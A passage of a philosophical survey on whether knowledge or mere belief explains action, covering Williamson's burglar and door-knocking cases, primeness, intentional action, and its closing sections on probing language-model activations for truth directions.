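Someone replied to McGlynn's post that whenever a belief is unsafe, something makes it so, such as a false premise or an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence, and that in most cases this could affect behaviour. McGlynn answered with a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. A man drinks a glass of water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. He could easily have been mistaken in thinking he was drinking pure water, but nothing is wrong with his actual situation.

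Neta and Rohrbaugh use the case to argue that the man does know, so knowledge doesn't have to be safe. If they are right, the burglar in the coin-toss case knows too, so he isn't a counterexample to the recipe. But Williamson can't say this while holding that knowledge has to be safe. His recipe is a good way to look for cases in which knowledge makes a difference, but he has not shown that it always produces one.

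### Belief that will survive scrutiny

Magnus and Cohen, who also reject Williamson's separate argument that knowledge cannot be split into an inner and an outer part, try to identify what makes the difference at the door. They distinguish the visitor's state when he knocks from his state a few minutes later. Let K₀ mean that he knows you are in when he knocks, and M₀ that he merely believes it truly. K₁ and M₁ are the same states later on. N means that you don't answer, and R that he reflects on why he thought you were in. Their argument has four steps:

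1. Pr(offence | M₁) = Pr(offence | K₁). If he still believes that you are in, he will be equally cross whether or not he knows it.
2. Pr(M₁ | N and M₀) = Pr(K₁ | N and K₀). Leaving reflection aside, your silence should shake both beliefs equally, provided he is equally confident in each case.
3. Pr(M₁ | N, R and M₀) < Pr(K₁ | N, R and K₀). If he reflects, a mere true believer may discover that he reasoned badly, while a knower has no such mistake to discover.
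4. Pr(offence | N and K₀) > Pr(offence | N and M₀). Knowing makes offence more likely.

The last step follows if a visitor who gets no answer is sure to reflect, and if his state when he knocks affects his reaction only through his later state. In that case, the second step describes only what we would expect before accounting for reflection. Magnus and Cohen doubt that anyone can say whether the resulting difference is large enough to matter without making up implausibly precise probabilities.

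Made-up probabilities can show how the argument works. Suppose that after reflection, 90% of knowers and 50% of mere true believers still think that you are in. Of those who still think so, 80% take offence, and nobody else does. Then 72% of knowers take offence, compared with 40% of mere true believers. The whole difference arises because more knowers keep their belief. Among visitors whose true belief will survive reflection, 80% take offence, whether or not they know.

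Magnus and Cohen propose true belief that will survive scrutiny as a substitute for knowledge. In the example, it predicts offence better than knowledge does, because a visitor who knows that you are in can forget this or wrongly talk himself out of believing it. They grant that Williamson could instead cite knowledge that will survive scrutiny, which would predict equally well, but they see no reason to prefer it.

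Magnus and Cohen argue that their substitute does not explain the visitor's anger by a later event, even though it describes his present state by what will happen to it. They say the belief survives scrutiny before he gets angry, and survives because of facts that already hold when he knocks. "Will survive scrutiny" stands in for those facts, which a theory of how beliefs persist would have to specify.

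They apply the same idea to another of Williamson's examples, in which a celebrity commits murder in front of several people and then sets out to kill the witnesses. Williamson says she may spare those who have a true belief that she did it but don't know it, since they would not stand up to cross-examination. But a witness whose belief is persistent enough to convince a jury is a danger to her whether or not that belief amounts to knowledge.

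Logins replies that "belief that will survive scrutiny" can mean two things. It might mean a stubborn belief, but many burglars who know about the diamond are not stubborn. Or it might mean a belief that is secure with respect to the truth, whatever later inquiry may bring, but Logins suspects that the phrase then implicitly refers to knowledge.

It seems that a true belief can also survive without stubbornness or knowledge. Suppose the burglar with the false tip about the bed finds a large dog asleep on it, so he leaves the bed until last. His true belief that there is a diamond in the house survives until morning, although he is not stubborn and never knew it was there. But this also shows a weakness in the substitute, because his belief survived thanks to the dog. Whether a belief "will survive scrutiny" can therefore depend on things that have little to do with the believer's state of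 mind.

Williamson also cannot easily equate knowledge with Magnus and Cohen's substitute for it, belief that will survive scrutiny. They point out that he denies knowledge can be defined as belief plus further conditions. If their substitute is equivalent to knowledge, it looks like such a definition.

Logins also suggests why knowledge would keep a burglar searching. He imagines pairs of burglars who differ only in that one knows the diamond is there and the other merely believes it truly. Each burglar then comes across some modest evidence against the belief, such as an empty safe. More of the burglars who know will keep their belief, so knowledge is more resilient than mere true belief. This is plausible, but it supports Magnus and Cohen as much as Williamson. If knowledge predicts a long search because it makes the belief resilient, then a resilient belief that isn't knowledge should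 also predict a long search.

### Belief that lasts all night

Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, argues that the best explanation of the burglar's behaviour mentions only his beliefs. The burglar believed there was a diamond in the house when he went in and kept believing it all night, which Kipper calls continuous belief. Like Williamson, Kipper treats a high correlation as a sign of a good explanation, and he finds that searching all night correlates more strongly with continuous belief than with knowledge on entering.

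Searching the house all night also correlates more strongly with believing throughout the night that the diamond is there than with knowing it throughout the night. The burglar can lose the knowledge in many ways and keep the belief. If an accomplice slips out with the diamond at two in the morning, the burglar no longer knows that it is in the house, but he will probably go on looking.

Another set of invented numbers shows how continuous belief can explain why knowledge predicts action better than mere true belief. Suppose that 90% of burglars who know about the diamond on entering still believe in it at dawn, compared with 30% of those who merely believe truly. Suppose also that 95% of burglars whose belief lasts search all night, compared with 5% of the others. Burglars who know on entering then have an 86% chance of searching all night, and those who merely believe truly have a 32% chance.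 But once we know that a burglar's belief lasted, the chance is 95% whichever state he started in, so continuous belief screens off the initial knowledge.

Logins answers that Kipper has found a correlation, not a causal explanation. If Logins walks around his office all afternoon while digesting his lunch, the digesting and the walking go together very reliably, but the digesting does not make him walk. Williamson asked which features of the situation when the burglar entered led him to stay, and a belief that lasts until morning is not one of them.

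The comparison with digestion is unfair to Kipper. If someone convinced the burglar at two in the morning that there was no diamond, he would leave, whereas Logins could stop digesting and keep walking. By Woodward's interventionist test, the burglar's belief at that hour that there is a diamond is a cause of what he does next.

Logins's better reply is that the same argument would make every initial state dispensable, including the burglar's initial beliefs, desires and intentions. A state that lasts throughout an action will always correlate with the action more closely than whatever started it. Yablo makes a similar point about causes that work through intermediate steps. A car that gets from London to Edinburgh has petrol in its tank all the way. This correlates with arriving better than a full tank in London does, because the tank might leak, but the full tank still helps to explain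 why the car arrived.

Kipper grants that Williamson's explanation is better than belief-based explanations if we consider only facts from before the action, but he denies that this helps show that knowledge is a mental state. The two explanations are compatible, because knowing about the diamond on entering can explain why the burglar's belief lasted, and the lasting belief can explain why the burglar kept searching. On this account, knowledge affects the search only through the belief.

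### Explaining an emotion

Logins has another argument, which would hold even if belief explained every action, because taking offence is an emotion rather than an action. The visitor is angry that you are in and not opening the door, and on a common view nobody can be angry that something is so unless it is so. Robert Gordon, whom Logins cites, puts anger in a large group of "factive emotions" that also includes gladness, shame and regret, and holds that they all require knowledge. Other philosophers dispute this. Logins assumes only that what such emotions are about must typically be true. A visitor who knows that you are in is more likely to still have a true belief about it after knocking for several minutes, and so more likely to be angry that you don't answer.

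Truth matters in this argument partly because of how Logins describes what needs explaining. Suppose you slipped out of the back door just before the visitor arrived. He might bang on the door and scowl exactly as he would have if you were inside. On the common view, he would not be angry that you were in, because you were not. But his continuing belief that you were in is enough to explain the banging and scowling. Even to explain anger that does require truth, Logins again relies on the fact that beliefs that amount to knowledge tend to last.

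### Which beliefs people cite

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' judgements about which explanation sounds better. Psychologists have studied similar judgements in people with no stake in the debate. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, investigated which of a person's many beliefs other people choose to mention. Forty-one Americans watched animations of a player trying to reach a treasure chest behind locked doors. Some of the keys were hidden in boxes, which the player had to open to see inside. The animations used six maps, each in three versions.

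After each animation, the participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs, according to which description they would be most likely to give. The instructions asked which statements felt most natural and did not mention explanation. The researchers then tried to predict the rankings with a computer model that could score each statement in three ways:

- Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given what an observer has seen.
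- Informativity is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the map but has drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
- Causal relevance is how much the belief matters to what the player does.

If the player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" has high causal relevance. "She believes that box 2 is empty" may be true and informative, but it explains much less about why she is going there.

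To measure causal relevance, the researchers used the model to work out what the player would do if the statement were made true or false of her by a hypothetical intervention. They combined the results in this formula:

causal relevance = [(1 − n) × necessity]ᵃ × [n × sufficiency]ᵇ

Necessity is the probability that the player would have acted differently if the statement had been false. Sufficiency is the probability that she would have acted as she did if it had been true. The quantity n is the probability that the statement would be true, given only earlier events, and a and b are weights that the researchers chose to fit the participants' rankings. The factor 1 − n prevents a belief from counting as a cause if the player was bound to have it, as anyone who has just looked into an empty box is bound to believe that it is empty.

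| Basis of the model's ranking | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance predicted the rankings better than accuracy and informativity combined, and adding them to it made almost no difference. Causal relevance had more freedom to fit the data than accuracy alone because it has two adjustable weights, but accuracy and informativity together also have two. The low figure for accuracy is harder to interpret because the participants had little chance to show that they cared about truth. Ying and colleagues expected people to prefer true statements to false ones, so they deliberately chose statements that were all plausible.

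The result suggests that people who describe someone's beliefs try to pick out those that made a difference to what the person did, even if nobody asks for an explanation. It does not show whether they would rather cite knowledge than true belief. Some of the statements used the word "knows", but the model equated knowledge with true belief, so it would have given the same score to a lucky guess and a well-founded belief with the same content.

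### Whether people notice knowledge before belief

Other psychological research does distinguish knowledge from belief. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, observes that psychologists routinely include knowledge in their lists of mental states, while most philosophers leave it out. She argues that the psychologists are right. She concludes from studies of children and animals that attributing a mere belief to someone is considerably harder than attributing knowledge, and that the ability to track what others know comes first.

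In a later review, summarised by Logins, Phillips and colleagues use four signs that a mental capacity is basic: other primates have it, it appears early in childhood, it works automatically, and people keep it despite very different experiences or other cognitive deficits. They find some of the evidence inconclusive but think some of it shows that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief.

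Logins also describes experiments by John Turri on how people predict behaviour. In one, participants read about a woman called Laurie and judged whether she knew that Josh was in the apartment, whether she believed it, and whether she would say so. Their predictions of what she would say were more closely associated with their judgements about what she knew than about what she believed. In another, judgements about knowledge also contributed to faster predictions.

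The most striking evidence comes from rhesus macaques, which *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) discusses. The monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while the person's view was blocked, either the fruit moved out of its box and straight back in, or the box merely opened and closed. Monkeys tend to look longer at events they don't expect. They looked longer when the person reached into the wrong box than when she reached into the right one, but only if the fruit had stayed in its box.

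In both conditions the person would still believe, truly and with good reason, that the fruit was in its original box. If the monkeys had been tracking her beliefs, they should have reacted the same way in both. Williamson concludes that they stopped treating her as knowing where the fruit was once it had moved without her seeing it. He compares this to Gettier's examples. The experimenters say only that the monkeys represent whether someone is aware of something, a distinction Williamson finds unclear.

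McGlynn has questioned whether the research as a whole shows that people acquire the concept of knowledge first. In a 2017 article that Logins discusses, McGlynn says that Nagel interprets the evidence unevenly. She credits young children with understanding a mental state when they succeed at tasks about knowledge or ignorance, but prefers a more modest explanation when they succeed at nonverbal false-belief tasks. Logins finds an answer in a later article by Nagel. To make sense of how someone is interacting with her surroundings, an observer has to treat that person's mental state as being about some fact in those surroundings. Attributing states that involve facts may therefore make it possible to attribute false beliefs later. This makes the uneven treatment less odd, but further experiments would have to settle whether children develop in this order.

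Logins tentatively argues that if Nagel and Williamson are right about the order, this supports the view that knowledge itself explains some actions better than belief. He admits that there is a gap between how people attribute a state and what the state is like, and suggests closing it with the principle that the ways people ordinarily describe mental states are fallible evidence about them.

Nagel notes that people naturally but mistakenly feel that an "impetus" inside a moving object carries it along, and she thinks the feeling that mental states are located entirely inside people may be a similar illusion. If so, the natural feeling that knowledge is a mental state in its own right could be an illusion too. Nagel grants that we can't infer the nature of mental states directly from how people ascribe them.

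Williamson's account of why knowledge is easier to attribute also gives a sceptic an argument. An observer can often see whether someone is facing an apple with her eyes open and nothing in the way. It is much harder to tell what she would believe if she were dreaming or mistaken. Knowledge also takes less effort to track, because an observer can start from her own picture of the world and note what others can't see. Williamson grants that these facts don't establish that a scientific theory has to give knowledge the same priority, though he thinks they count in favour of it. But they would make knowledge convenient to track even if beliefs, rather than knowledge, caused people's actions.

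Someone who sees a burglar watch the owner put a diamond in a drawer can predict that the burglar will search the house thoroughly. The prediction is equally good whether he keeps searching because of his knowledge or only because of a belief that is hard to shake, given how he acquired it. To tell these two explanations apart, we would need to compare burglars whose beliefs are equally hard to shake but only some of whom know. Asking observers how they would describe the burglar cannot replace that comparison. The treasure chest experiment cannot replace it either, because Ying and colleagues built their model so that the player's beliefs determine how likely she is to make each move.

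## Whether a state that depends on the outside world can explain action

Some philosophers think knowledge is the wrong kind of thing to cause an action, because whether someone knows something depends partly on facts outside her head. Stephen Stich wrote in 1978 that what knowledge adds to belief is "psychologically irrelevant".

### Causes act where they are

Magnus and Cohen reconstruct the reasoning behind this view, drawing on Stich, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn:

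- A psychological explanation groups a person with others who have the same causal powers, and applies a rough generalisation about what such people do.
- A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like in itself. McGinn compares minds with billiard balls, whose effects depend on the properties they have where they collide.
- Whether a belief is true usually depends on things outside the believer's head.
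- Nobody can know a falsehood, so knowing also depends on things outside the head, and psychological explanations should not cite it.

Stich's version allows an explanation to cite only what a person would share with an exact replica. Drayson calls this principle psychological internalism in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*. She points out that it is a rule for explaining behaviour, not a theory of what mental states are, so someone could adopt it because it fits how scientists work.

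Human replicas exist only in thought experiments, but anyone who has a language model's weights can copy the model. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Lyon would not change a copy's answer about where the tower is, because the tower can affect that answer only through what is already in the weights or the prompt. McGinn's premise about causes seems right here, whatever it implies about knowledge.

The problem is that the argument also applies to belief. Williamson's two pilots are identical inside, but each has beliefs only about his own ocean. If the content of beliefs depends on the believer's surroundings in this way, a replica need not share her beliefs, and by the same argument, explanations of action shouldn't cite them either.

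Fodor and others answer by dividing belief into two factors. On their account, someone believes that tigers growl if she has a mental representation that is stored the way beliefs are stored and that means that tigers growl. The representation is in her head, so it can cause her actions, while its meaning may depend on her surroundings. The belief counts as a cause in a derivative sense, through the representation. Both pilots can turn back for the same reason because their representations have the same effects.

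Knowledge could have the same structure, but many philosophers would say that its inner part is just belief, perhaps with a justification. In that case, as Magnus and Cohen explain, citing someone's knowledge would be a long-winded way of citing her belief. It would also explain fewer actions, since people also act on beliefs that aren't knowledge.

### Williamson's three cases

Williamson replies that neither belief nor knowledge divides in this way. *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004), a set of course notes, defines his terms. A condition is narrow if exact inner duplicates always share it, and environmental if it depends only on what is outside the person. A composite condition is a narrow condition and an environmental condition joined by "and". Any other condition is prime.

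To show that a mental state is prime, Williamson describes two cases in which someone is in the state, then builds a third by combining the inside of one with the outside of the other. If the state were composite, its narrow part would carry over from one case and its environmental part from the other, so the person in the third case would be in the state too. If she isn't, the state is prime.

His example uses schmigers, imaginary animals that look just like tigers. In each case, the believer remembers the animals she met in one place and has completely forgotten those she met in the other.

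| | Tigers live in | Schmigers live in | She remembers animals from | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | the mountains | the jungle | the mountains | Tigers growl |
| Case 2 | the jungle | the mountains | the jungle | Tigers growl |
| Case 3 | the jungle | the mountains | the mountains | Schmigers growl |

In case 3, she is the same inside as in case 1, and her surroundings are the same as in case 2. But the animals she remembers are schmigers, so she has no belief about tigers.

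The course notes explain why no other choice of parts would help. The strongest narrow condition that the belief implies is being an inner duplicate of someone who has it, and the strongest environmental condition is being in surroundings exactly like those of someone who has it. The believer in case 3 meets both conditions, and therefore any weaker ones that the belief implies, but she lacks the belief.

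Williamson gives a similar argument about knowledge. In his example, Smith and Brown both tell you that an election was rigged. In one case, you trust only Smith, and only Smith is trustworthy. In a second case, the same is true of Brown. You know about the rigging in both cases. But if your state of mind from the first case were combined with the world from the second, you would trust only Smith when only Brown was trustworthy, so you wouldn't know about the rigging.

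If these arguments work, belief is prime too, so a critic who rejects knowledge as a cause because it is prime must also reject belief. *Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* (2006), a blog post, objects that the election argument ignores whether reliable testimony produced your belief, which the post counts as part of the outside world. Reliable testimony did produce it in the case where you trust Brown and he is trustworthy, but not in the combined case. However, whether it did depends on you as well as on Brown, so it isn't an environmental condition in Williamson's sense. The objection does suggest that the two parts of knowledge might be connected.

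### Two factors that can't be shuffled

Magnus and Cohen develop this idea for belief. They point out that in Fodor's account, the representation that the person stores has to be the very one that means that tigers growl:

There is a representation φ such that: she stores φ, and φ means that tigers growl.

The two requirements can't vary independently, because both concern φ. Similarly, for you to have posted a letter that arrived, the letter you posted must be the same one that arrived. The stored representation comes from encounters with tigers in case 2 and from encounters with schmigers in case 3, so for Fodor's purposes the two cases differ externally.

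So belief can be prime in Williamson's sense and still contain an inner part that causes action. Magnus and Cohen note that Williamson admits his argument fails against accounts that connect the inner and outer factors. He replies that such accounts help his opponents only if the inner part is good enough for psychological explanation, and he doubts that it is.

This seems to be what the dispute should be about. An activation pattern might represent the Eiffel Tower partly because of how the tower affected the training text. No one could then split the model's belief-like state into a condition on its activations and a separate condition on the world. Researchers could still study what the pattern does, but that would leave open whether the pattern explains the output as well as the belief-like state does.

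### Generality on both sides

An opponent of Williamson could also give up looking for one narrow condition that fits every knower, and instead explain a particular burglar's long search by two complete physical descriptions, one of his insides and one of the rest of the world. If physical facts fix all the others, the two descriptions together guarantee that he knows about the diamond.

Williamson answers that the explanation would be less general. Drayson defines accuracy and generality in terms of probability. An explanation is more accurate the more likely the action is given the condition it cites, and more general the less likely the action is without that condition. If a man has food poisoning, "his chicken was undercooked" is a more accurate explanation than "it was something he ate", and more general than one that adds the beans, beets and cider in which the chicken simmered.

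A complete description of the burglar and the house would include the neurons that control his eye movements and the way the diamond bends light. He would have searched all night even if these details had been different. An explanation that cites his knowledge leaves them out, just as "red" leaves out the exact shade in Yablo's pigeon example.

In *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, Molyneux (2007) resists Williamson's argument and concludes that broad mental states are causally inert. Logins describes two of Molyneux's cases. In one, a perfect physical duplicate replaces the burglar just before he reaches the house. The duplicate has had no contact with the house or the diamond, so he doesn't know there is a diamond inside. In the other, someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. Molyneux says that both men would ransack the house all night, as the original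 burglar does. The burglar's knowledge explains only the search in the original case, so Molyneux thinks that a narrow state shared by the men in all three cases must be the better explanation.

The burglar whose diamond has gone still believes that it is in the house, so his case is a problem for explanations that cite knowledge or true belief, but not for those that cite belief alone. The duplicate's case is a problem for those too, because if he can't think about that particular house, he can't believe that there is a diamond in it. Anyone who rejects "he knew" as an explanation because of the duplicate must also reject "he believed", unless belief has a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the head.

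Logins replies that this is the wrong sort of generality. Williamson claims that knowledge explains some actions, not that it explains every action of a similar kind. To refute him, Logins argues, an opponent would have to do more:

- show that a narrow state explains persistence across the great variety of burglar and door-knocking cases, and that people who give up early lack it;
- explain why everyone naturally credits knowledge instead.

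Logins is right that two burglars can do the same thing for different reasons, but it also matters how common such cases are. If a high correlation is the sign of a good explanation, these cases hardly count, because duplicates don't exist and people rarely remove diamonds minutes before a burglary. For a language model, however, cases like the missing diamond are common. A minister may leave office after developers have collected the training text, and the model will go on naming her as the minister.

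Logins's second demand is easier to meet than the demand to identify the narrow state, since people may credit someone with knowledge only because knowledge is easier to track than belief. A belief that is difficult to shake is an obvious candidate for the narrow state, but how long a belief lasts also depends on what evidence the burglar comes across, and that isn't in his head.

### The burglar and the notebook

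Drayson finds the same appeal to generality in an argument about where the mind stops. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has a poor memory and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, and conclude that part of what realises his belief is outside his body.

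An internalist would divide this supposed belief into an inner part, Otto's belief that the address is in his notebook, and an outer fact about what is written there. Clark and Chalmers think this adds an unnecessary step. As Drayson reconstructs their point, Otto would also have gone to 53rd Street if he had circled the museum on a map, had the address tattooed on his arm or remembered it. "He believes that the museum is on 53rd Street" covers all these possibilities, unlike "he believes that the address is in his notebook".

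Drayson concludes that, other things being equal, anyone persuaded by the appeal to generality in one case should accept it in the other. This creates a difficulty for Clark, who in later work treats a mental state as a physical vehicle that carries content, such as a brain state or a page of a notebook. A vehicle's effects depend on its physical or functional properties, which don't include the truth of its content. Clark would therefore have to reject Williamson's argument about knowledge while keeping the argument about Otto. Williamson doesn't face this difficulty because he thinks of mental states as conditions that people are in, rather than items located inside people.

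Researchers who look for a model's beliefs in its activations are in much the same position as Clark, because an activation pattern is the same whether or not its content is true.

Drayson grants that the appeal to generality might fail in both cases. She mentions Yablo's suggestion that explanations citing knowledge may be too general to explain much, and Molyneux's point that losing one explanatory virtue may bring a gain in another. Which explanation is better also depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why Otto took out his notebook, the better answer is that he believed the address was in it.

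### Trying and succeeding

Inner states alone explain less of what people do than they first appear to. In *Knowledge in Action*, Gibbons (2001) asks why Alice stopped her car at a red light. Her belief that the pedal works the brakes and her wish to avoid an accident can't fully explain why she stopped, because a driver with the same belief and wish but faulty brakes would have rolled into the junction.

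The psychologist might offer to explain only why Alice pressed the pedal, or only why she moved her leg, but both depend on her surroundings, since the pedal could have jammed or someone could have glued her shoe to the floor. Only the fact that Alice tried to stop doesn't depend on them. Stich hoped to keep more than this by allowing any description of behaviour that would also fit a replica in the same setting, such as "performing a weld". Gibbons objects that such descriptions still depend on the setting, since Wilbur performs a weld but his replica with a clogged torch doesn't.

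A psychology limited to attempts would leave out a lot. People buy a product by handing over cash, clicking a button or signing a form, so everyone can be buying it without making the same kind of bodily movement.

Gibbons also thinks that arguments from duplicates assume what they are supposed to show. When we imagine a duplicate of Alice in a car with bad brakes, we copy her beliefs but not their truth, then say that the two drivers behave in the same way. They do so only if we have already decided to ignore whether the car stops. Similarly, the burglar whose diamond has gone opens the same drawers as the original burglar, but he won't find it. Something inside both men may explain why they open the drawers, but an explanation of why one of them found a diamond has to mention that it was there. In the same way, something inside a model may explain why it writes "Paris", but an explanation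 of why it answered correctly has to mention that Paris is the right answer.

This doesn't yet show that knowledge is needed. Molyneux's physical duplicate has no knowledge of the diamond and perhaps no belief about it, but he can find it too, because his inner state and the diamond's presence are enough.

### Doing something intentionally

Gibbons's case for knowledge rests on the difference between succeeding and succeeding intentionally. Pavese (2021) retells one of his examples in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*. Mary plants a bomb in her uncle's house, moves to a safe distance and presses a button on a remote control. A security satellite intercepts her signal and sends the uncle a warning, and the warning's frequency happens to set off the bomb. Mary has a true and justified belief that pressing the button will detonate the bomb. She means to kill her uncle and she does, but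 Gibbons and Pavese say that she doesn't kill him intentionally.

Pavese adds the case of Daniel, who has instructions to stop at any barn he comes to on a road lined with fake barns. He drives past a fake because it offers too little shade, then stops at the next one, which happens to be the only real barn. He intended to stop at a barn and did so, but only by luck. In her view, belief is enough to explain why someone tries, but explaining an intentional success requires knowledge. She supports this with an argument:

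1. An intentional action is under the agent's control.
2. An action that succeeds by too much luck is not under the agent's control.
3. An action that rests on a Gettiered belief about how to do it, one that is justified but true only by luck, succeeds by too much luck.
4. So an action that rests on such a belief is not intentional.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Pavese counts a success as too lucky if the same attempt would have failed in many similar situations. Even an archer who knows what she is doing would miss in some of them, because of a gust of wind or an unsteady hand. Someone with a Gettiered belief would fail for these reasons too, and also in the situations where his belief is false, so Pavese concludes that he would fail in many.

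This doesn't follow. If wind would spoil one attempt in a hundred and a false belief would spoil another, 98 in a hundred would still succeed. Pavese also allows that a batter who misses nineteen times out of twenty can hit the ball intentionally the other time. She lets the required chance of success vary with the task, but then she needs to explain why a Gettiered belief always lowers the chance below what the task requires.

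Suppose a pilot called Bob learns to fly from an impostor who means to give him bad advice, in a simulator the impostor has fitted with a randomising device. By chance, the simulator behaves normally and the advice is all correct. Jason Stanley and Williamson introduced this example to show that know-how can't depend on this kind of luck, but Yuri Cath uses it to argue that it can. Cath says that Bob can now fly as well as Joe, who had a proper instructor and a working simulator, and that Bob flies intentionally. Pavese replies that Bob doesn't know he is landing the plane by following the instructions, and that it sounds wrong to say he lands it intentionally without knowing this.

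Whoever is right about the word "intentionally", Bob's luck was in how he learned to fly, and his landings are as reliable as Joe's. He resembles the model that learned the Eiffel Tower's location from novels that happened to be right. True beliefs about how to fly explain Bob's repeated safe landings as well as they explain Joe's. Joe's knowledge adds to the explanation only if we also want to know why his landings count as intentional.

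Pavese also weakens what the agent has to know. Suppose Mary's bomb will fail only if she wins a lottery with a trillion tickets. Many philosophers hold that nobody can know in advance that a ticket will lose, so Mary doesn't know the bomb will go off. But if it does, she surely kills her uncle intentionally. Pavese answers that Mary knows the bomb is very likely to go off, and that this is enough. The answer is plausible, but it means someone can succeed intentionally without knowing that she will.

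### Does knowledge leave belief with nothing to do?

Kim argued that brain states leave mental states with nothing to cause. *A Causal Exclusion Problem for Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar argument about knowledge and belief. It targets the view that knowledge implies belief, can't be reduced to true belief plus something else, and has an indispensable role in causing action. The paper combines this view with a principle of causal exclusion and with explanatory realism, roughly the idea that a correct explanation must pick out a real connection in the world. It concludes that whenever someone knows something, her belief in it causes nothing.

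This would be a strange result. If the burglar knows about the diamond, his knowledge makes him search and his belief does nothing. If he has been misled about where it is hidden, his belief makes him search, although he opens the same first drawer in both cases. The paper also argues that if we should accept only things that cause something, we have no reason to suppose that people who know something also believe it. That would undermine the claim that knowing something implies believing it.

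The paper answers several objections and leaves others for defenders of knowledge-first epistemology to develop. One possible reply uses Yablo's pigeon example. Being scarlet implies being red without making the redness irrelevant, even though scarlet isn't red plus a separate ingredient. Similarly, knowing could imply believing without taking over belief's causal role. Belief might then better explain why the burglar opened the first drawer, and knowledge why he was still searching at dawn. This reply requires giving up the exclusion principle for states this closely related. Anyone who does so can't use the same principle against the inner states that realise belief.

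In *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation*, Jackson (2009) offers a way to avoid the problem. He argues that knowing is a composite state but still has a distinctive role in causal explanations of behaviour. Someone in a deep coma knows nothing because she isn't in the right inner state, and nobody knows that all swans are white because some swans are black. If the burglar's belief is part of his knowledge, the two need not compete as causes, just as a short circuit doesn't compete with "a short circuit near dry timber" as the cause of a fire.

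## What can be read off a model's activations

If representationalists are right about belief, a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has an internal state that researchers should be able to find. Their main tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information off the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim she is thinking about.

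### How to build a probe for truth

A researcher starts with statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and labels the true ones 1 and the false ones 0. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 statements on six topics, including the true statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the false statement "The hyena has a freshwater habitat."

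She runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer. She usually records them for the last token, because information in these models flows only forwards through the text. In "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only the recorded activations.

Next she fits the probe to the labels. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

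p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 2.5 and a p of 0.92, so the probe classifies it as true. A statement with activations (−0.5, 1) gets a total of −2 and a p of 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to the labels. The trained weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. True statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

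Finally, she tests the probe on statements that were not used to train it. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, because a probe that had only learned which cities are in Libya would not work on statements about hyenas.

A probe could also succeed because it is flexible enough to find a pattern in almost any numbers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the real ones. So the probes were detecting something the model had acquired in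 training, though it was not necessarily truth.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's method on Meta's LLaMA 30b. On topics the probes were not trained on, their accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and the layer.

However, the statements contained hardly any negations. Levinstein and Herrmann made new test sets by negating the scientific facts and the statements about companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained a second set of probes on more data, including the original positive facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

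| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The results for companies were similar. Before the extra training, accuracy on negated statements was between 43% and 56%, and afterwards it was still at most 63%.

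The probes were not just ignoring "not", since a probe that did so would have scored only about 18% on the negated facts. But they were clearly not detecting whether the model represented a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. They compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background, and then labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

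Adding negations to the training data would rule out one feature that correlates with truth but leave many others. Researchers have to label the statements correctly, so they choose uncontroversial ones. Nearly all of the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on these statements as one that detected truth. The two probes would give different results only on statements that are true but not commonly believed, which is where a probe would be most useful.

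Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If a model represents one of them as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe's two outputs should add up to 1. Training penalises the probe when they don't:

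consistency loss = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]²

A probe could meet this demand by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues add a penalty for sitting on the fence:

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The probe's total loss is the average over all pairs of the two losses added together. Some examples show how this works:

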